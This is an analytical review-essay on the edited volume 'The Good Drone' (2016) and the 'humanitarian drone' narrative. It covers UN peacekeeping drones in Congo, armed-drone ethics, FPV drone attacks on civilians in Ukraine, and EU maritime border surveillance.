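# The Good Drone (2016), edited by Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert

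## What the book is and what it argues

*The Good Drone* (2016) is a collection of academic essays about what people mean when they call a drone "good", and how that label serves those who make, buy and fly drones. Here, "drone" means any aircraft with no pilot on board, whatever its size and whether or not it is armed. The editors, Kristin Bergtora Sandvik and Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert, were both researchers at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Routledge published the hardback in September 2016 and a paperback in 2018, though some catalogues date the book to 2017. It has about 200 pages, made up of the editors' introduction, "What Does It Take to Be Good?", and eight chapters.

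The posts in the table are those that PRIO listed when it announced the book.

| Chapter | Authors |
|---|---|
| 1. Targeted "Killer Drones" and the Humanitarian Discourse: On a Liaison | Susanne Krasmann (University of Hamburg) |
| 2. Lifting the Fog of War? (on drones in UN peacekeeping) | John Karlsrud (Norwegian Institute of International Affairs), Fredrik Rosén (Danish Institute for International Studies) |
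| 3. Poison Pill or Cure-All: Drones and the Protection of Civilians | Kristoffer Lidén (PRIO), Kristin Bergtora Sandvik (University of Oslo and PRIO) |
| 4. Creating the EU Drone: Control, Sorting, and Search and Rescue at Sea | Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert (PRIO) |
| 5. The Public Order Drone: Proliferation and Disorder in Civil Airspace | Kristin Bergtora Sandvik |
| 6. A Revolution in Agricultural Affairs: Dronoculture, Precision, Capital | Brad Bolman (Harvard University) |
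| 7. Wings for Wildlife: the Use of Conservation Drones, Challenges and Opportunities | Serge Wich (Liverpool John Moores University), Lorna Scott (freelance), Lian Pin Koh (University of Adelaide) |
| 8. Drone/Body: the Drone's Power to Sense and Construct Emergencies | Mareile Kaufmann (University of Oslo and PRIO) |

### The setting

The United States armed its first Predator drone in 2001 and later used armed drones to kill suspected militants in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. For many people the word "drone" came to mean that campaign, and most academic work on drones dealt with it too.

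Meanwhile, aid workers had begun to fly drones. Some of these surveyed damage in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake, but *Drones for Good?*, a companion article by Sandvik, Jumbert and Lohne, dates the breakthrough of small, handheld models to Typhoon Haiyan, which hit the Philippines in November 2013. There, the Swiss non-profit Drone Adventures mapped the damage with the eBee, a foam aircraft that weighs 1.6 pounds and costs about $25,000. The US Air Force sent the Global Hawk, a surveillance aircraft with a wingspan of 131 feet, and its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, featured the flights in an advertising brochure. In February 2015 the United Arab Emirates awarded $1 million to the Gimball, a drone from the Swiss firm Flyability, in a competition called "drones for good". The Gimball can survive collisions, enter a burning building through a one-foot opening and send back video to help rescuers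 find victims.

The editors had been working on the subject for some time. Sandvik and Lohne (2014), in *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone*, described the humanitarian drone, meaning one used or promoted for disaster relief and aid, as a "war dividend". Surveillance drones, cargo drones and possibly armed drones would move from the battlefield to relief operations, and Sandvik and Lohne asked whether military ideas about surgical precision, targeting and distance would come with them. iRevolutions' *The Rise of the Humanitarian Drone* (2014), a blog post by an advocate of small drones, welcomed the article but objected that it left out small drones, which the post said aid groups were already using cheaply and ethically. The objection has some merit, since an ex-military surveillance aircraft comes with a high price and a military reputation that a foam aeroplane mostly lacks. The book covers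 a wider range of machines, including the small drones that conservationists use to count orangutans.

A year later, in *Les drones humanitaires*, Sandvik and Jumbert (2015) asked both what drones can do for humanitarianism and what humanitarianism is doing for drones. The book grows mainly out of the second question.

### The argument

The editors use "the Good Drone", with capitals, to mean the story that drones save lives and serve the public, rather than any particular aircraft. Their argument about this story consists of four claims.

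1. People call drones good in several senses: efficient, cheap, precise, safe for the operator, life-saving.
2. They carry the moral credit that a drone earns in one task over to other tasks that resemble it.
3. Manufacturers and governments gain legitimacy from that credit.
4. The story returns to warfare, as the claim that drones make war more humane.

Routledge's summary of the book covers the many senses of "good" and the return to war. The point about credit carrying over and most of the detail about manufacturers come from the companion article, which cites the book as forthcoming.

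According to Sandvik's *African Drone Stories* (2015), the book's introduction lists many meanings of "good", from efficiency, low cost and better bureaucratic decisions to global justice and social change. The companion article, which examines these meanings more closely, describes a drone as efficient if it reaches difficult places more easily than people can and does the job more precisely. This assumes that the drone works as programmed, which is a large assumption given that Sandvik and colleagues cite more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001.

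"Cheap" may refer to the aircraft's price compared with that of a helicopter or a patrol, or to a full weighing of costs and benefits. It also depends heavily on which drone is meant. An hour of Global Hawk flight costs about $15,000, more than half the price of an eBee. "Precise" is applied to missile strikes, farming and the search for a missing person. A drone is safe for its operator, who is somewhere else, but not necessarily for the people underneath it.

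Most of these words describe how well a drone does a job and leave open whether anyone should do it. Only the life-saving sense is moral on its face, and even then one has to ask whose life is saved. An official can therefore give evidence that a drone is cheap and precise and get credit for its being humane without arguing that it is. Sandvik and colleagues find a similar confusion between legality and legitimacy. A government may insist that a targeted killing was legal while much of the public thinks it illegitimate, and a journalist may break the law by filming police violence from a drone but have the public's approval.

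If a drone saves lives by finding survivors faster than human rescuers do, it acquires what Sandvik and colleagues call "a humanitarian sensibility". Its supporters then make that quality "travel" by attaching it to similar tasks in other operations and relabeling those operations as humanitarian. For example, a camera that finds people in the sea can serve a rescue service or a border guard, and one that counts elephants can also lead armed rangers to poachers.

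In some cases the analogy is sound. If a thermal camera can pick out a person in cold water off one coast, it can do so off another. But the inference fails when the speaker moves from what the sensor detects to what the operation is for, because the sensor doesn't determine who gets the picture or what they do with it. Arguments for commercial drones can make a similar leap. Sandvik quotes Jonathan Ledgard, the director of a cargo-drone project called Afrotech, who expected the first loads to be units of blood for dying children and later aircraft to carry 20 kilos or more over several hundred kilometres. Ledgard also thought that drones might one day carry perhaps 40 percent of African trade. The need for blood is a good reason to deliver it by drone, but it does little to support using drones for freight.

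There is plenty of evidence that the drone industry wants legitimation, which means making a technology or practice publicly acceptable, whether or not it is legal or effective. Salon's *Drones' new weapon* (2012) describes how the main US trade group, the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), responded to the columnist Charles Krauthammer's call for a ban on drones in American airspace. In May 2012, days after that call, its president, Michael Toscano, told a reporter that he had hired a public relations firm and planned to publicise drone inspections of the Fukushima nuclear plant and the BP oil spill. "You have to keep repeating the good words," he said. The same year, according to a Guardian report that Sandvik quotes, a British lobbying group recommended painting drones in bright colours and decorating them with humanitarian advertisements, so that they would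 look less like the ones in war zones.

The New Republic's *Drone Lobby Works Its Image Problem* describes a 2013 AUVSI gathering in Virginia with the theme "The Reapers Come Home". Attendees agreed that the word "drone" had to be dropped. A retired Air Force colonel told them that Seattle's police chief had alarmed city officials with a black drone, and that the manufacturer then came back with a pink one it planned to name the Soft Kitty 2000.

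The effort to present drones as a force for good continued after the book was published. In June 2019 a British industry body, the Drone Industry Action Group, proposed ten monthly campaigns of "drones for good" stories, in a plan later posted as *Drone IAG initiative* (2022). It aimed the human-interest ones at the groups with the most negative views. It sought £85,000, partly from the government, and had £5,000 in cash pledges. The budget was very small compared with the £42 billion that the same document gives as the possible value of the UK drone economy by 2030.

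Sandvik and colleagues distinguish two industry motives. Aid agencies are a possible market for drones, and the search for humanitarian uses also helps rebrand drones for everyone else. They suspect that the supply came first, with manufacturers offering drones before identifying a humanitarian problem for them to solve. Sandvik and Lohne had warned earlier that aid organisations might end up helping the industry make its moral case. By the time the book appeared, however, attention was already shifting to how drones can help. Soesilo and Sandvik describe this shift in *Drones in Humanitarian Action*, a survey of aid workers, while repeating that the idea of the humanitarian drone began with the industry's wish for "legitimacy and moral capital".

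The argument about governments has less support. The companion article mostly presents them as users who describe peacekeeping, policing or wildlife protection in ways that make drones look like the obvious answer. That is plausible, but the article has no source inside a ministry who is as frank as Toscano.

According to Routledge's summary, others have taken the Good Drone story back into the debate on drone warfare "as a strategy to make war 'more human'". PRIO's announcement of an earlier workshop on the "good drone" describes how this might happen. Drones gain a good reputation from relief work, and people then come to see that goodness as a hidden quality of the hardware itself, of unmanned flight and precise delivery. By this logic, the pilot of an armed drone becomes a kind of humanitarian worker.

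This is the weakest part of the argument, at least as a claim about which story came first. In that 2012 interview Toscano also defended drones in foreign wars, arguing that they meant less risk to American troops and less collateral damage. President Obama had justified armed drones over Libya as protection for civilians in 2011. Both statements predate Typhoon Haiyan, the supposed breakthrough for small drones in relief. The advocates whom Sandvik and colleagues cite argue that drones give a better view of the battlefield, are precise and keep soldiers at home, and none of those arguments depends on the use of drones in disaster relief. Sandvik and Lohne had themselves traced the influence in the opposite direction, from military thinking to aid. The safest reading may be that both sides use the same words (precision, distance, no boots on the ground) and that each use makes the other sound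 more natural. Routledge's summary says only that the return to war "is suggested", which seems about right.

### Between determinism and constructivism

An older dispute about technology in general underlies the argument. Technological determinists hold that a technology's effects follow from its own properties. Sandvik and colleagues find this view both among critics of targeted killing, who treat the drone itself as the problem, and among enthusiasts who believe the drone itself changes everything. Social constructivists think that politics, law and users determine what a technology is and does. In their view, a drone mostly reveals existing power relations.

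The editors aim to "chart a path between determinism and constructivism", according to the introduction, as quoted in Bracken-Roche's (2018) review, also titled *The Good Drone*. In the companion article, this path is the view that society and technology shape each other. Money, professional habits and political conflict influence which drones companies build, and the finished drones then make some projects easier.

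The editors hold that the absence of a crew matters because it changes what a minister can order without risking a pilot's life, and so changes the politics of the order, though courts, voters and allies still influence the decision. A strict determinist might say instead that governments will fight more wars once no pilot can die in them. A strict constructivist would answer that governments decide on wars for political reasons and would find other means. Scholars use the term "materiality" for the difference that physical features such as the missing crew make. This is why the book deals with the mere presence of an unmanned object overhead as well as the tasks it performs.

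The editors also concede in the introduction, in a passage that Bracken-Roche quotes, that drones are not "pre-destined" to be good or bad; they "are tools that can be used in good or bad ways". Read alone, this means that a tool is neutral and only its user deserves praise or blame, but the companion article flatly denies that technology is neutral. The two positions are compatible if the editors mean that a drone's features influence its users' choices without determining them. Nobody who accepts the concession can condemn a rescue drone merely because the technology has a military past, or excuse an armed one because a similar aircraft once found a lost child.

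However, a middle position, in which both the machine and its setting matter, can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. For the theory to be informative, each chapter's author has to name the feature involved, show what it made easier, and compare the case with one in which people did the same work by other means.

### Did the story change anyone's mind?

The industry's statements leave little doubt that it meant to rebrand drones, but they don't show that the rebranding worked. Sandvik and colleagues seem aware of this, since in their conclusion they leave the "indirect legitimating effects" of the Good Drone to future research.

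Seattle is a small counterexample. Days after the industry gathering heard about the pink drone, the city's mayor barred the police from using any drones.

Better evidence comes from survey experiments in the United States. In the experiments described in *Public Opinions of Unmanned Aerial Technologies in 2014 to 2019*, researchers randomly varied the technology's name, purpose, user and degree of autonomy, and the way they described its benefits, with 576 respondents in 2014 and 301 in 2015. *A Drone by Any Other Name*, the 2018 paper from this work, reported that purpose and framing affected public support but the name used for the technology did not. A security purpose lowered support and an environmental purpose raised it, each accounting for roughly 7 to 8 percent of the variation in answers. Framing, meaning whether the technology was described as promoting a benefit or preventing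 a harm, accounted for less than half a percent.

So the lobbyists who wanted to ban the word "drone" were probably wasting their effort. Paola Santana, co-founder of the drone-delivery company Matternet, had a better explanation. She told the trade site DRONELIFE (2014) that the problem was what people used drones for, and that perception would change as soon as the use did.

These results support the editors' premise that purpose matters to how people judge a drone, but they do not test whether approval of rescue drones carries over to other drones. Testing this would require telling one group about a rescue drone and another group nothing, then asking both about police or armed drones. None of the work that the editors cite in the companion article's discussion of rebranding reports such a comparison, and without one, the claim that people accept other drones because they like rescue drones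 remains a conjecture.

Aid workers are a narrower public, but their approval is what makes other people see a drone as humanitarian. Soesilo and Sandvik collected 194 survey responses between November 2015 and January 2016. About 60 percent viewed drones in humanitarian work favourably and 22 percent unfavourably. Of the 51 respondents who had used drones or looked into them, 43 were favourable, compared with 40 of the 82 who had done neither. In follow-up interviews, some said they had begun the survey sceptical and warmed to drones after reading its list of possible uses. This is the closest evidence in this material of the Good Drone story persuading someone, but it is weak because the survey has no earlier figure for comparison, the respondents volunteered, and one of the channels that distributed it was a network that promotes humanitarian drones. Many of the critics also said they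 feared confusion with military drones, so the humanitarian label had not removed the military association. Sandvik's later article for The Cipher Brief, *The Whimper Not Bang of Humanitarian Drones*, likewise describes the link with military power as a strong deterrent to aid agencies.

Opinion has moved since, at least in Britain. NATS's *Public support for drones in the UK reaches new heights* (2025) puts support for drones in emergency response at 86 percent, up from 76 percent a year before, and for infrastructure inspection at 81 percent, up from 71. NATS, the air traffic service that commissions the survey, contrasts this with 2021, when only 29 percent thought that the benefits of drones outweighed the negatives. But that was a harder question, and a respondent could easily have said no to it while approving of drones in emergencies. The one-year rise is real, but by then drones were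 also routinely carrying blood samples over London for the National Health Service, and the survey can't separate the effect of that service from that of the stories about it.

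## Humanitarian claims for drones in war, peacekeeping and emergencies

### The armed drone as a humane weapon

The humanitarian case for armed drones, as Sandvik and colleagues summarise it, starts with surveillance. A large drone can circle above a house for hours while its crew, at a distant base, watches who comes and goes. Defenders think this helps the crew tell fighters from civilians and judge whether the likely harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military gain. The law of war requires anyone who plans an attack to do both. Defenders also argue that drones are more precise than earlier bombing from fighter planes and keep soldiers at home. Some also expect killing selected people to shorten a conflict and stop it growing into full-scale war.

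The case for calling a missile humanitarian also depends on the premise that governments will use force anyway. If they will, the only choice is between weapons, and whoever picks the least harmful one seems to be acting out of concern for the people on the ground. Sandvik and colleagues quote one commentator who calls combat drones the "most discriminatingly humanitarian technology" available.

Whether drones are the least harmful option depends on the alternative. They compare well with bombers, but the comparison with ground troops, who can at least try to take a suspect prisoner, is harder to judge. Geographical Imaginations' *Theory of the drone 12*, a commentary on the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's critique of drones, notes that American night raids in Afghanistan also killed many civilians, more than 1,500 by the journalist Gareth Porter's estimate.

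Precision also helps only once somebody has chosen the right target. Technology and Society's *Drone Warfare*, a book review, makes this point about wars against insurgents, where people's involvement ranges from shooting in uniform to merely passing on information. Accurate aim doesn't help a crew decide how much involvement makes someone a legitimate target. Defenders of drones can partly answer this objection by pointing to the video. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Ideology of the drone*, the French scholar Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer argues that the feed records the crew as well as the target, so military investigators can check afterwards how the crew behaved. That is an advantage over a rifle if the investigators are willing to review the recording.

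Susanne Krasmann's chapter examines how the precision of drones changes the way people think about killing, more than whether drones are precise. In Bracken-Roche's summary, Krasmann takes a "biopolitical" view, which treats politics as the management of a population's life, and argues that the drone helps protect the social body by making it visible. Krasmann also concludes that the drone's precision in war is what makes it troublesome in humanitarian settings. For example, a rescue team wants to pick out each person in a flooded street to reach them, while a targeting team wants the same picture to decide whom to spare and whom it may kill. Because the targeting team can promise to kill so selectively, its work begins to sound like rescue, and officials can present a killing as a measured, almost caring act.

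A defender could accept all of this and still prefer the accurate missile to the inaccurate one. Krasmann's point applies to the earlier decision about whether to kill at all, which the comparison between weapons leaves out.

Sandvik and colleagues argue that supporters who present drones as a more humanitarian way to fight may help to legitimise the use of force in general. Some observers go further and say that armed drones now push governments into military action, so that the scale of a campaign depends on how many people a drone can target rather than on strategy. Sandvik and colleagues also expected looser American export rules and growing Chinese and Israeli sales to make drone strikes a substitute for political settlements.

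If they are right, the premise that force will happen anyway is partly false, because the drone's low cost and the lack of risk to a crew are part of the reason force is used. Suppose a drone strike kills half as many civilians as an air strike, but a government orders three times as many strikes. Civilian deaths then rise by half, even though each strike is more humane. To show that this has happened, someone would have to estimate how many strikes a government would have ordered without drones, which Sandvik and colleagues do not do.

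### The UN's drones in Congo

The case for the Good Drone seems stronger in peacekeeping, because the aircraft are unarmed and protecting civilians is part of the job. The book's main example is MONUSCO, the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

In November 2012 the rebel group M23 captured the eastern city of Goma while UN peacekeepers were stationed there. Critics called the mission ineffectual and incompetent. In March 2013 the Security Council gave it a Force Intervention Brigade, with troops from Malawi, Tanzania and South Africa and orders to "neutralize" and "disarm" armed groups. The same year the Council allowed the UN to hire surveillance drones for the mission.

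*The MONUSCO Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2014), an article in the journal *Conflict Trends*, describes the timing of the brigade and the drones as a coincidence, because UN officials had been trying to get drones for years. Dorn and Webb (2017), in *Eyes in the sky for peacekeeping*, date two failed attempts to 2006–2007 and 2008–2009 and blame reluctance within the mission and slow purchasing. Other countries had already flown drones alongside UN missions, but MONUSCO's were the first under the UN's own control. In 2006, Belgian drones in Congo revealed that the Congolese government was importing tanks by rail in breach of Security Council resolutions.

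The UN hired five Falco drones from the Italian company Selex ES for €10 million a year. Headquarters avoided the word "drone" because of its association with targeted killing, and called them "unarmed unmanned aerial vehicles". The first two took off in December 2013 to watch the borders with Rwanda and Uganda, which rebels crossed to fight in Congo, according to Defense Daily's *U.N. Deploys Drones For First Time In Peacekeeping Mission*. At the launch, the head of UN peacekeeping said that peacekeeping had finally entered the 21st century, according to *Drones in UN peace operations*, a page from DIIS, the Danish institute where Rosén worked.

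M23 had already announced the end of its rebellion in November, after the mission attacked it with helicopters and long-range artillery, so the drones did not contribute to its defeat.

The drones' clearest contribution was letting the UN mission watch at night, when much of the smuggling and many of the atrocities happened. UN aircraft had flown mostly by day because the mission had no way to search for a downed crew in the dark. A drone has no crew to search for, and its infrared camera works without light. This is also a good example of materiality, since the absence of a crew on board made the night flights possible.

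In May 2014 a drone on a training flight over Lake Kivu spotted a sinking boat, and its operators guided peacekeepers in inflatable boats to the survivors. They saved 14 people. Sandvik and colleagues report that MONUSCO officials repeatedly cited the rescue, to both journalists and the researchers, as proof of the drones' humanitarian value. But the drone found the boat by luck, and the rescue shows little about whether drones protect villages from militias, which was their stated purpose and a harder task.

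Hervé Ladsous, then the head of UN peacekeeping, said experience had shown that drones were effective in protecting civilians. A 2017 policy brief from the Kofi Annan International Peacekeeping Training Centre reported that the UN assessed its Congo drones favourably and planned to repeat the experiment elsewhere. In both cases, the UN was judging drones it had bought itself. A fairer test would compare attacks on civilians, or peacekeepers' response times, in places with and without drone flights. None of these accounts includes that comparison.

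There are reasons to expect modest results. Five drones had to cover a country almost the size of Western Europe. Dorn and Webb count about 15 people in the mission's analysis centre and half a dozen in its drone cell; a similar American operation would have had several hundred. In January 2013, Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, asked how drones would contribute to keeping the peace. The Global Observatory considered the question fair, though ironic coming from him. Even when drones provide information, the mission may not send a patrol. An article on openDemocracy warned that people who see a UN drone overhead may expect help, and that the mission's reputation will suffer if none comes.

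Kagame's question was ironic because many people suspected Rwanda of backing M23, which it denied. One of its diplomats at the UN had objected that Africa "must not become a laboratory for intelligence devices from overseas", but Rwanda dropped its opposition once Kagame came out in favour. If Rwanda had something to hide on its border, it had an obvious motive to object. Its objection still had some basis, because nobody had settled who would own the footage or how long the UN could keep it. Some countries that supplied peacekeepers had a less principled concern, that the drones might film their own troops misbehaving.

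Aid groups around Goma had more to lose, because they can work in rebel areas only as long as armed men believe they are neutral. They complained that the mission's drones blurred the line between military and humanitarian action. Local people had heard little about what the drones were for and assumed a military purpose. They were largely right, despite the Lake Kivu flight. Aid organisations said in a joint statement that the same aircraft should not do both kinds of work, and called mixing them a "clear compromise of neutrality". Applied strictly, this rule would have required the drone that came across a sinking boat on Lake Kivu to fly on, which no aid worker would want. It makes more sense as a rule against planning relief missions with military aircraft.

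One of the five drones crashed in farmland north of Goma in 2014. UN officials visited and promised compensation for the lost crops, but the money was slow to come and the wreckage lay in the field for eight months. The crash did far less damage than one near Kinshasa airport in 2006, when a Belgian drone killed one person and injured two. The neglect is more revealing than the accident because the farmers were among the civilians the mission was there to protect.

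### A first step towards armed UN drones?

Before the first flight, Karlsrud and Rosén (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder?*, had expected drones to help peacekeepers document abuses, follow arms smugglers and reach people in dangerous areas. They also argued that because the law of war obliges an attacker to take precautions against harming civilians, a mission that owns drones has to use them to check for civilians before it shoots. For this reason, they thought human rights groups might soon stop opposing UN drones and start demanding them.

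In their chapter, *Lifting the Fog of War?*, Karlsrud and Rosén (2016) still argue that drones can help the UN protect civilians, but they also ask whether surveillance drones are the first step towards armed ones. They would find this worrying, especially because the Security Council was giving missions increasingly forceful mandates.

The other case was Mali, where the Security Council told the UN mission in April 2013 to take "active steps" to keep armed groups from returning to northern towns. Swedish, Dutch and later German troops brought surveillance drones, and the mission assembled more than 300 intelligence staff. The UN at first delayed the drones because people might confuse them with those that France and the United States were flying against terrorist groups in the region.

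A decade later, the UN does not appear to have taken the step. The list of capabilities that the United Nations (2026) issued to troop-contributing countries in June describes unmanned systems as a way to improve "situational awareness", or knowledge of what is happening around a mission. Global Issues' *UN peacekeeping missions under strain as funding cuts and new threats grow* (2026) also reports that missions use drones for awareness and to protect their own forces.

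The more pressing change has been in drones that the UN does not operate. Drone warfare connected with Sudan's civil war has caused UN casualties and forced the mission in Abyei, an area that both Sudan and South Sudan claim, to abandon positions including a logistics base. The UN Department of Operational Support's *Decision on Issue Papers* (2026) records that a UN working group agreed in January 2026 to add systems to detect and counter drones to the manual governing mission equipment. In eastern Congo, both the army and M23 have been building up drone fleets since 2022. M23 took Goma again in January 2025, and many experts think it could not have done so without drones, according to allAfrica's *Have Drones Given M23 a Regular Army's Reach in Eastern DR Congo?* (2026).

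So Karlsrud and Rosén's fear has not come true in the form they described. But the line between armed and unarmed drones was never as firm as the UN's choice of name suggested, because a mission can use unarmed drones to help kill people with other weapons. MONUSCO already had attack helicopters, and Karlsrud and Rosén themselves listed better targeting among the benefits of surveillance. In Afghanistan between 2009 and 2011, drones released only 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that the US Air Force used, yet according to the commentary on Chamayou they played a vital part in the release of many others.

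### What surveillance costs, and what it picks out

Kristoffer Lidén and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's chapter, "Poison Pill or Cure-All", examines what civilians get in return for being watched. Bracken-Roche reports that it starts from the idea of a right to protect, sets out the benefits of drones, and then stresses the need to address the harms that constant surveillance and data collection may cause where there is already discontent.

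Congo shows why such harms are hard to contain. Footage that helps peacekeepers spot an approaching militia also records where villagers live and when they go to their fields. If it leaks, the militia can use it to find them. Even without a leak, there is a risk of function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it. MONUSCO had a mandate both to protect civilians and to support the Congolese government, so it had a reason to share footage with an army that some of those civilians might fear.

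Everyone under a drone loses privacy every day, but the drone helps protect them only when a threat appears, an analyst notices it and troops are close enough to act. Where troops can't come, people give up their privacy without being any safer. The number of patrols on the ground therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the camera, which is a reason to doubt that drones will let a mission manage with fewer soldiers.

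In the closing chapter, Mareile Kaufmann argues that a drone's sensors imitate the human senses, and that this gives drones a power to "construct" emergencies as well as detect them. In a phrase that Bracken-Roche quotes, such technologies change the "relationships, practices, and epistemologies of emergency governance". Epistemologies here are ways of knowing. For example, an agency might learn of a disaster from a thermal image or from a village nurse.

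In April 2014 a MONUSCO drone sent back the heat signatures of 10 to 15 people on the Rwandan border at night, which helped the mission identify smuggling. The sensor detected only body heat. The people looked suspicious because they were at a border at night and the mission was looking for smugglers, whereas in a flooded valley the same heat signatures would have been taken for survivors.

Kaufmann's claim is convincing in its modest form, that sensors influence which emergencies get a response. A stronger version would go too far, because emergencies happen whether or not a camera records them. Drones are good at finding collapsed roofs, fires and people in open water, but poor at finding hunger or cholera. An agency that relies on them will probably send more help to the emergencies they detect well, unless it also has people on the ground asking questions. Researchers could test this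 by comparing where agencies sent help before and after they adopted drones.

### Drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine

When the book appeared, the argument about humane weapons concerned large aircraft such as the Predator. Much of the killing near the front line in Ukraine is now done with first-person-view (FPV) drones, small commercial machines that a pilot steers by live video. ASIS International's *Short Range, High Impact* describes how Ukrainian soldiers began attaching explosives to hobby drones and flying them into tanks about a year after Russia's full-scale invasion, at a cost of less than about $800. Russian forces then expanded their own use of FPV drones.

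A UN investigation has since found that Russian units used such drones to attack civilians. Its first report on the subject, in May 2025, covered Kherson and nearby places, where drones had killed roughly 150 civilians since July 2024, according to JURIST's *UN investigators*. Its second, in October, extended the finding to more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro's right bank, according to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's press release *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity targeting civilian population through drone attacks* (2025). The investigators concluded that units across the river, under a centralised command, had intentionally attacked civilians with short-range drones, and that the attacks amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population.

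Pilots hit homes, ambulances and fire engines. Often one drone broke a hole in a roof and a second dropped an explosive through it. The commission drew on 247 incidents whose locations it had established and on interviews with 226 people (Euromaidan Press, 2025). Russia denies targeting civilians.

In June 2026 short-range drones killed 89 civilians in Ukraine and injured 588, the highest monthly toll from these weapons that the UN has recorded since 2022. They caused about 30 percent of all civilian deaths that month. On 20 July an FPV drone destroyed a Ukrainian Red Cross team's marked van while the team was giving first aid in Vilniansk. The team had received a warning and nobody was hurt. Danielle Bell, who heads the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, said that people near the front describe "feeling hunted" while shopping or walking a dog.

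These findings show that a better view does not necessarily lead to fewer civilian deaths. The pilots had the advantages cited in the humane-weapon argument: a live picture, an accurate weapon and no risk to themselves. But a pilot who can tell a soldier from a woman on a bicycle can spare the woman or chase her. The view reduces harm only if the pilot wants to avoid harming civilians or answers to someone who will punish them for it. Vilmer's point about video as a check on crews has the same limit, because a recording does not protect civilians if it goes to the commanders who ordered the attacks on them.

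The drone's features explain why this kind of attack was practical. It is cheap enough to use against a single car, it can follow a moving person, and its pilot can stay on the far side of a river. Artillery can destroy a street but can't easily pursue one ambulance along it. The commission applied its finding of crimes against humanity only to short-range drones, not long-range ones, which suggests that "drone" is too broad a category for judging the weapon. The camera also makes a claim of error less believable, because an FPV pilot usually has a picture of the target, while a gunner firing from miles away may not know who is in a house.

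The intention, however, came from the people using the drones. A quadcopter's design doesn't require its pilot to attack a fire brigade, and Ukrainian soldiers first used the same type of machine against armoured vehicles. The commission based its case on a pattern of conduct by units that it identified, under common command. It also investigated Russian allegations that Ukrainian forces had attacked civilians with drones in occupied areas, but could reach no conclusion because it had no access to the territory, feared for witnesses' safety and got no answers from the Russian authorities. Its findings therefore can't be used to compare how the two armies use the same weapon.

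They also don't show how many of the dead would have survived if Russia had lacked drones, since its forces had artillery and missiles too. A defender of the Predator could fairly object that these attacks don't settle whether an air force that tries to obey the law kills fewer civilians with drones than with jets. It may well do so, but many others now have drones too. According to the *Global Peace Index 2026*, cited by ASIS International, 565 armed groups carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025.

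## Drones for sea borders, policing, farming and wildlife

Chapters 4 to 7 deal with unarmed civilian drones. Most people will more readily accept that finding shipwrecked migrants or counting apes is good work than that a missile can be humane. In Chapters 4 to 6, the dispute is over what else the drones are for.

### Rescue and border control at sea

According to Follis, who studies Europe's response to boat disasters in the Mediterranean, EU officials wanted satellites, radars, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft to make border control there more efficient. Cecilia Malmström, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, and others insisted that the technology would also save lives. Fabrice Leggeri, then head of the EU border agency Frontex, made a similar claim in 2020 about the Heron, a large Israeli drone. The Irish Times' *Israeli drones an essential part of EU’s attempt to stop refugees*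 (2024) quotes him as saying that Frontex had tested the drone's ability to detect boats in distress and so help with "saving lives at sea".

In "Creating the EU Drone", Maria Gabrielsen Jumbert doubts that rescue was the main purpose of the EU's drone projects. As Bracken-Roche summarises the chapter, officials presented drones as a way to help migrants in trouble, but the projects mainly extended the reach of the border and the area under near-constant surveillance. Jumbert links the drone projects to wider EU projects for sorting travellers, which aim to keep desirable people and things in and undesirable ones out. In her earlier *Controlling the Mediterranean Space through Surveillance* (2013), she described how surveillance became an answer to every problem at the EU's sea borders.

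*Constructing the EU's high-tech borders* (Csernatoni, 2021) supports her. It examined several drone projects that the EU had endorsed and found an industry-driven approach that treated drones as a cure-all for failed migration policies. This is good evidence of how officials and companies thought about border drones, but not of what the drones did once they were flying.

Jumbert's later paper, *Control or rescue at sea?* (2018), complicates the argument. It compares the information that rescue and border control require with what radar, satellites and drones can supply. They can provide what rescuers need, such as a boat's position, but are much worse at providing what border officials want. A camera can't show, for example, whether a passenger has a claim to asylum. The technology therefore suits rescue, the publicly stated purpose, better than border control, the purpose Jumbert suspects.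 If people drown in view of a drone, the likely reason is how officials respond to the images.

A post on a University of Oxford law blog (2024) discusses a Human Rights Watch report which found that Frontex used drones to monitor migrant boats and passed the information to the Libyan coast guard, which intercepted the passengers and returned them to Libya. Frontex can answer that EU rules oblige it to alert the rescue centre responsible for the area, which off Libya is the Libyan one. The same message can therefore report people in distress and help the coast guard intercept them, and whether this is a rescue depends on whether one thinks people returned to Libya have been saved.

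A captain who comes across a sinking boat has a legal duty to help, but a drone carries no one with that duty and has no room for survivors. In 2019 the EU's naval mission in the area, Operation Sophia, withdrew its ships from the waters where most migrant boats had sunk, while surveillance from the air continued. CeSI's *Once migrants on Mediterranean were saved by naval patrols* quotes the think tank's director, Gabriele Iacovino, who called drones "a way to spend money without having the responsibility to save lives". By then 567 of the estimated 8,362 people who had attempted the crossing that year had died, or about 7 percent. Drones made it easier to keep watching without ships, but it would be unfair to blame the drones for those deaths, since governments could have used both.

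A drone that could drop a life raft would partly answer this objection, and the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), which lends drones to national coast guards, hired one. Osborne reports in *Life-Raft-Carrying RPAS Deployed On European Surveillance Mission* that EMSA has a four-year, €30 million contract with CLS, a subsidiary of the French space agency, for 2,300 flight hours by the Portuguese-made Tekever AR5. If EMSA spends the full sum on those hours, each costs about €13,000, roughly as much as an hour of the Global Hawk, although EMSA's price includes the aircraft, its pilots and the satellite link.

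Tekever's AR5 drone can drop a raft for eight people, and the company says the drone's software chooses when to release it. The raft could keep a fishing crew alive until a ship arrives but would do little for an overcrowded migrant boat. Tekever promotes the raft by citing the 2,500 marine casualties and incidents that EU states report each year, a figure that covers shipping in general.

EMSA said early on that states had requested the raft service, but that it had not yet started any raft flights because finding a location and getting permits took so long. Its later review of its drone services, covering 2017 to 2023, describes raft drops only as something states tried in exercises, including one in Italy in 2023. EMSA says that in search and rescue operations its drones have located small vessels in distress, monitored them until help arrived and found where an aircraft had crashed at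 sea.

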